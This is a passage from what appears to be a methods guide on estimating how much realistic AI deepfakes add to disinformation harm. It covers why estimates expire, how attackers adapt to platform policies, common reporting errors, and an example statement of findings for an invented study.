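An estimate can become outdated even if the tools stay the same. Suppose public warnings make people more suspicious, so that crude fakes mislead 1.5% of viewers instead of 2%, and realistic ones mislead 2.2% instead of 2.5%. Per million exposures, crude fakes would now mislead 15,000 people instead of 20,000, and realistic fakes 22,000 instead of 25,000. The warnings have reduced total harm, but the uplift from realism has risen from 5,000 people to 7,000, so a liar gains more from realism than before.

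Attackers also respond to what platforms do. If a platform halves the reach of realistic fakes but ignores crude ones, the number of people misled by realistic fakes falls from 25,000 to 12,500. Attackers who notice will go back to crude fakes and mislead 20,000. The policy then prevents 5,000 people from being misled, which equals the uplift from realism. If everyone switches to crude fakes, no measure that targets only realistic fakes can prevent more than this.

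Removing a campaign's accounts or websites may only have a brief effect. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, similar sites appeared within months. Daepp and colleagues reported that creators feared exposure, and creators may become bolder if they lose that fear.

An estimate can quickly become wrong as tools improve. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) argued that convincing deepfakes required so much effort that conventional media was often a simpler choice. Its example, a Tom Cruise deepfake, had taken months of training, expensive computer hardware and a skilled actor. The audio for the Biden robocall, which went out only weeks later, took less than 20 minutes to make. Audio is easier to fake than video, but an estimate that treated the effort behind the Cruise video as typical of all deepfakes would already have been wrong.

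An evaluator should therefore give each estimate an expiry date and say what would end it sooner. Reasons to re-estimate early include:

- raters find clips from a new tool clearly more realistic than those in the experiment
- the price or difficulty of making a fake falls sharply
- a large platform changes how it labels, ranks or removes fakes
- attackers start using a method that the model leaves out
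- recorded harm falls well outside the predicted range

The evaluator can update the estimate without repeating everything, starting by having a few hundred people rate new clips alongside the old ones. If the new clips look no more realistic and people react to the old ones as before, the effect per person probably still holds, and only output and reach need updating. The crude fakes need testing too, because ordinary editing tools also improve.

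### Common errors in reports

The numbers in the worked example can support four misleading sentences, each of which might look reasonable in a published report.

| Sentence in the report | What is wrong | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|
| "Realistic fakes misled 25,000 people, so realism is a major threat." | It compares the fakes only with no exposure. | Crude fakes would have misled 20,000, so realism added 5,000. |
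| "Viewers failed to spot 60% of the fakes, so the fakes deceived 600,000 people." | It treats detection accuracy as harm. | The fakes gave 25,000 people a false belief. |
| "The difference was not significant, so realism adds no harm." | It treats an uncertain result as zero. | Realism could have added up to 12,000 people. |
| "AI realism misled 10,000 more people." | It credits realism with the effect of volume. | Realism added 5,000 at constant exposure, and volume added the rest. |

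Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model for an error like the one about detection. The assessment relied mainly on how persuasive raters thought the model's messages were, but Chen and colleagues cite research showing that such ratings rarely match how much a message changes people's attitudes.

Stricter statistical standards can make it more tempting to mistake a failed test for proof of no effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about cause and effect. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but more real effects will fail the test. The guidelines also recommend reporting each effect's size with its interval, which makes that mistake harder to make.

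Reporting only that the result is "not significant" can understate the harm, and quoting only the upper limit of 12,000 can overstate it. A report and its press release should each give the best estimate and both ends of the interval in the same sentence.

### A model statement of findings

A reader should be able to tell from the main finding what the evaluator compared and when the result stops applying. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers name the exact version of the model they tested, report uncertainty and predict how results may change in the near future. The following statement does the same for an invented study that produced the interval in the worked example:

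In October 2026, UK adults who use social media saw 25 false claims about fictional officials. Realistic videos made with the invented tool ClipMaker 4.2 misled 0.5 percentage points more viewers than re-edited interviews making the same claims (95% interval −0.2 to 1.2, with about 14,000 judgements of each version). Viewers counted as misled if they held the false belief ten minutes after viewing, which one of the six reviewers considered too short to measure a lasting belief. At one million exposures to each version, the realistic videos would mislead 5,000 more people (−2,000 to 12,000), assuming that both versions reach the same number of people and that viewers watch them as attentively as they did in the study. Before the study, the evaluators defined an increase below one point as negligible and one above five points as serious. The result rules out a serious increase but does not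 establish that the increase is negligible. It does not cover greater volume, fraud, sexual imagery, general distrust or rare events such as bank runs. The estimate expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if at least 5 percentage points more raters take clips from a newer tool for genuine recordings. The evaluators expect newer tools to reach that threshold before 30 June.
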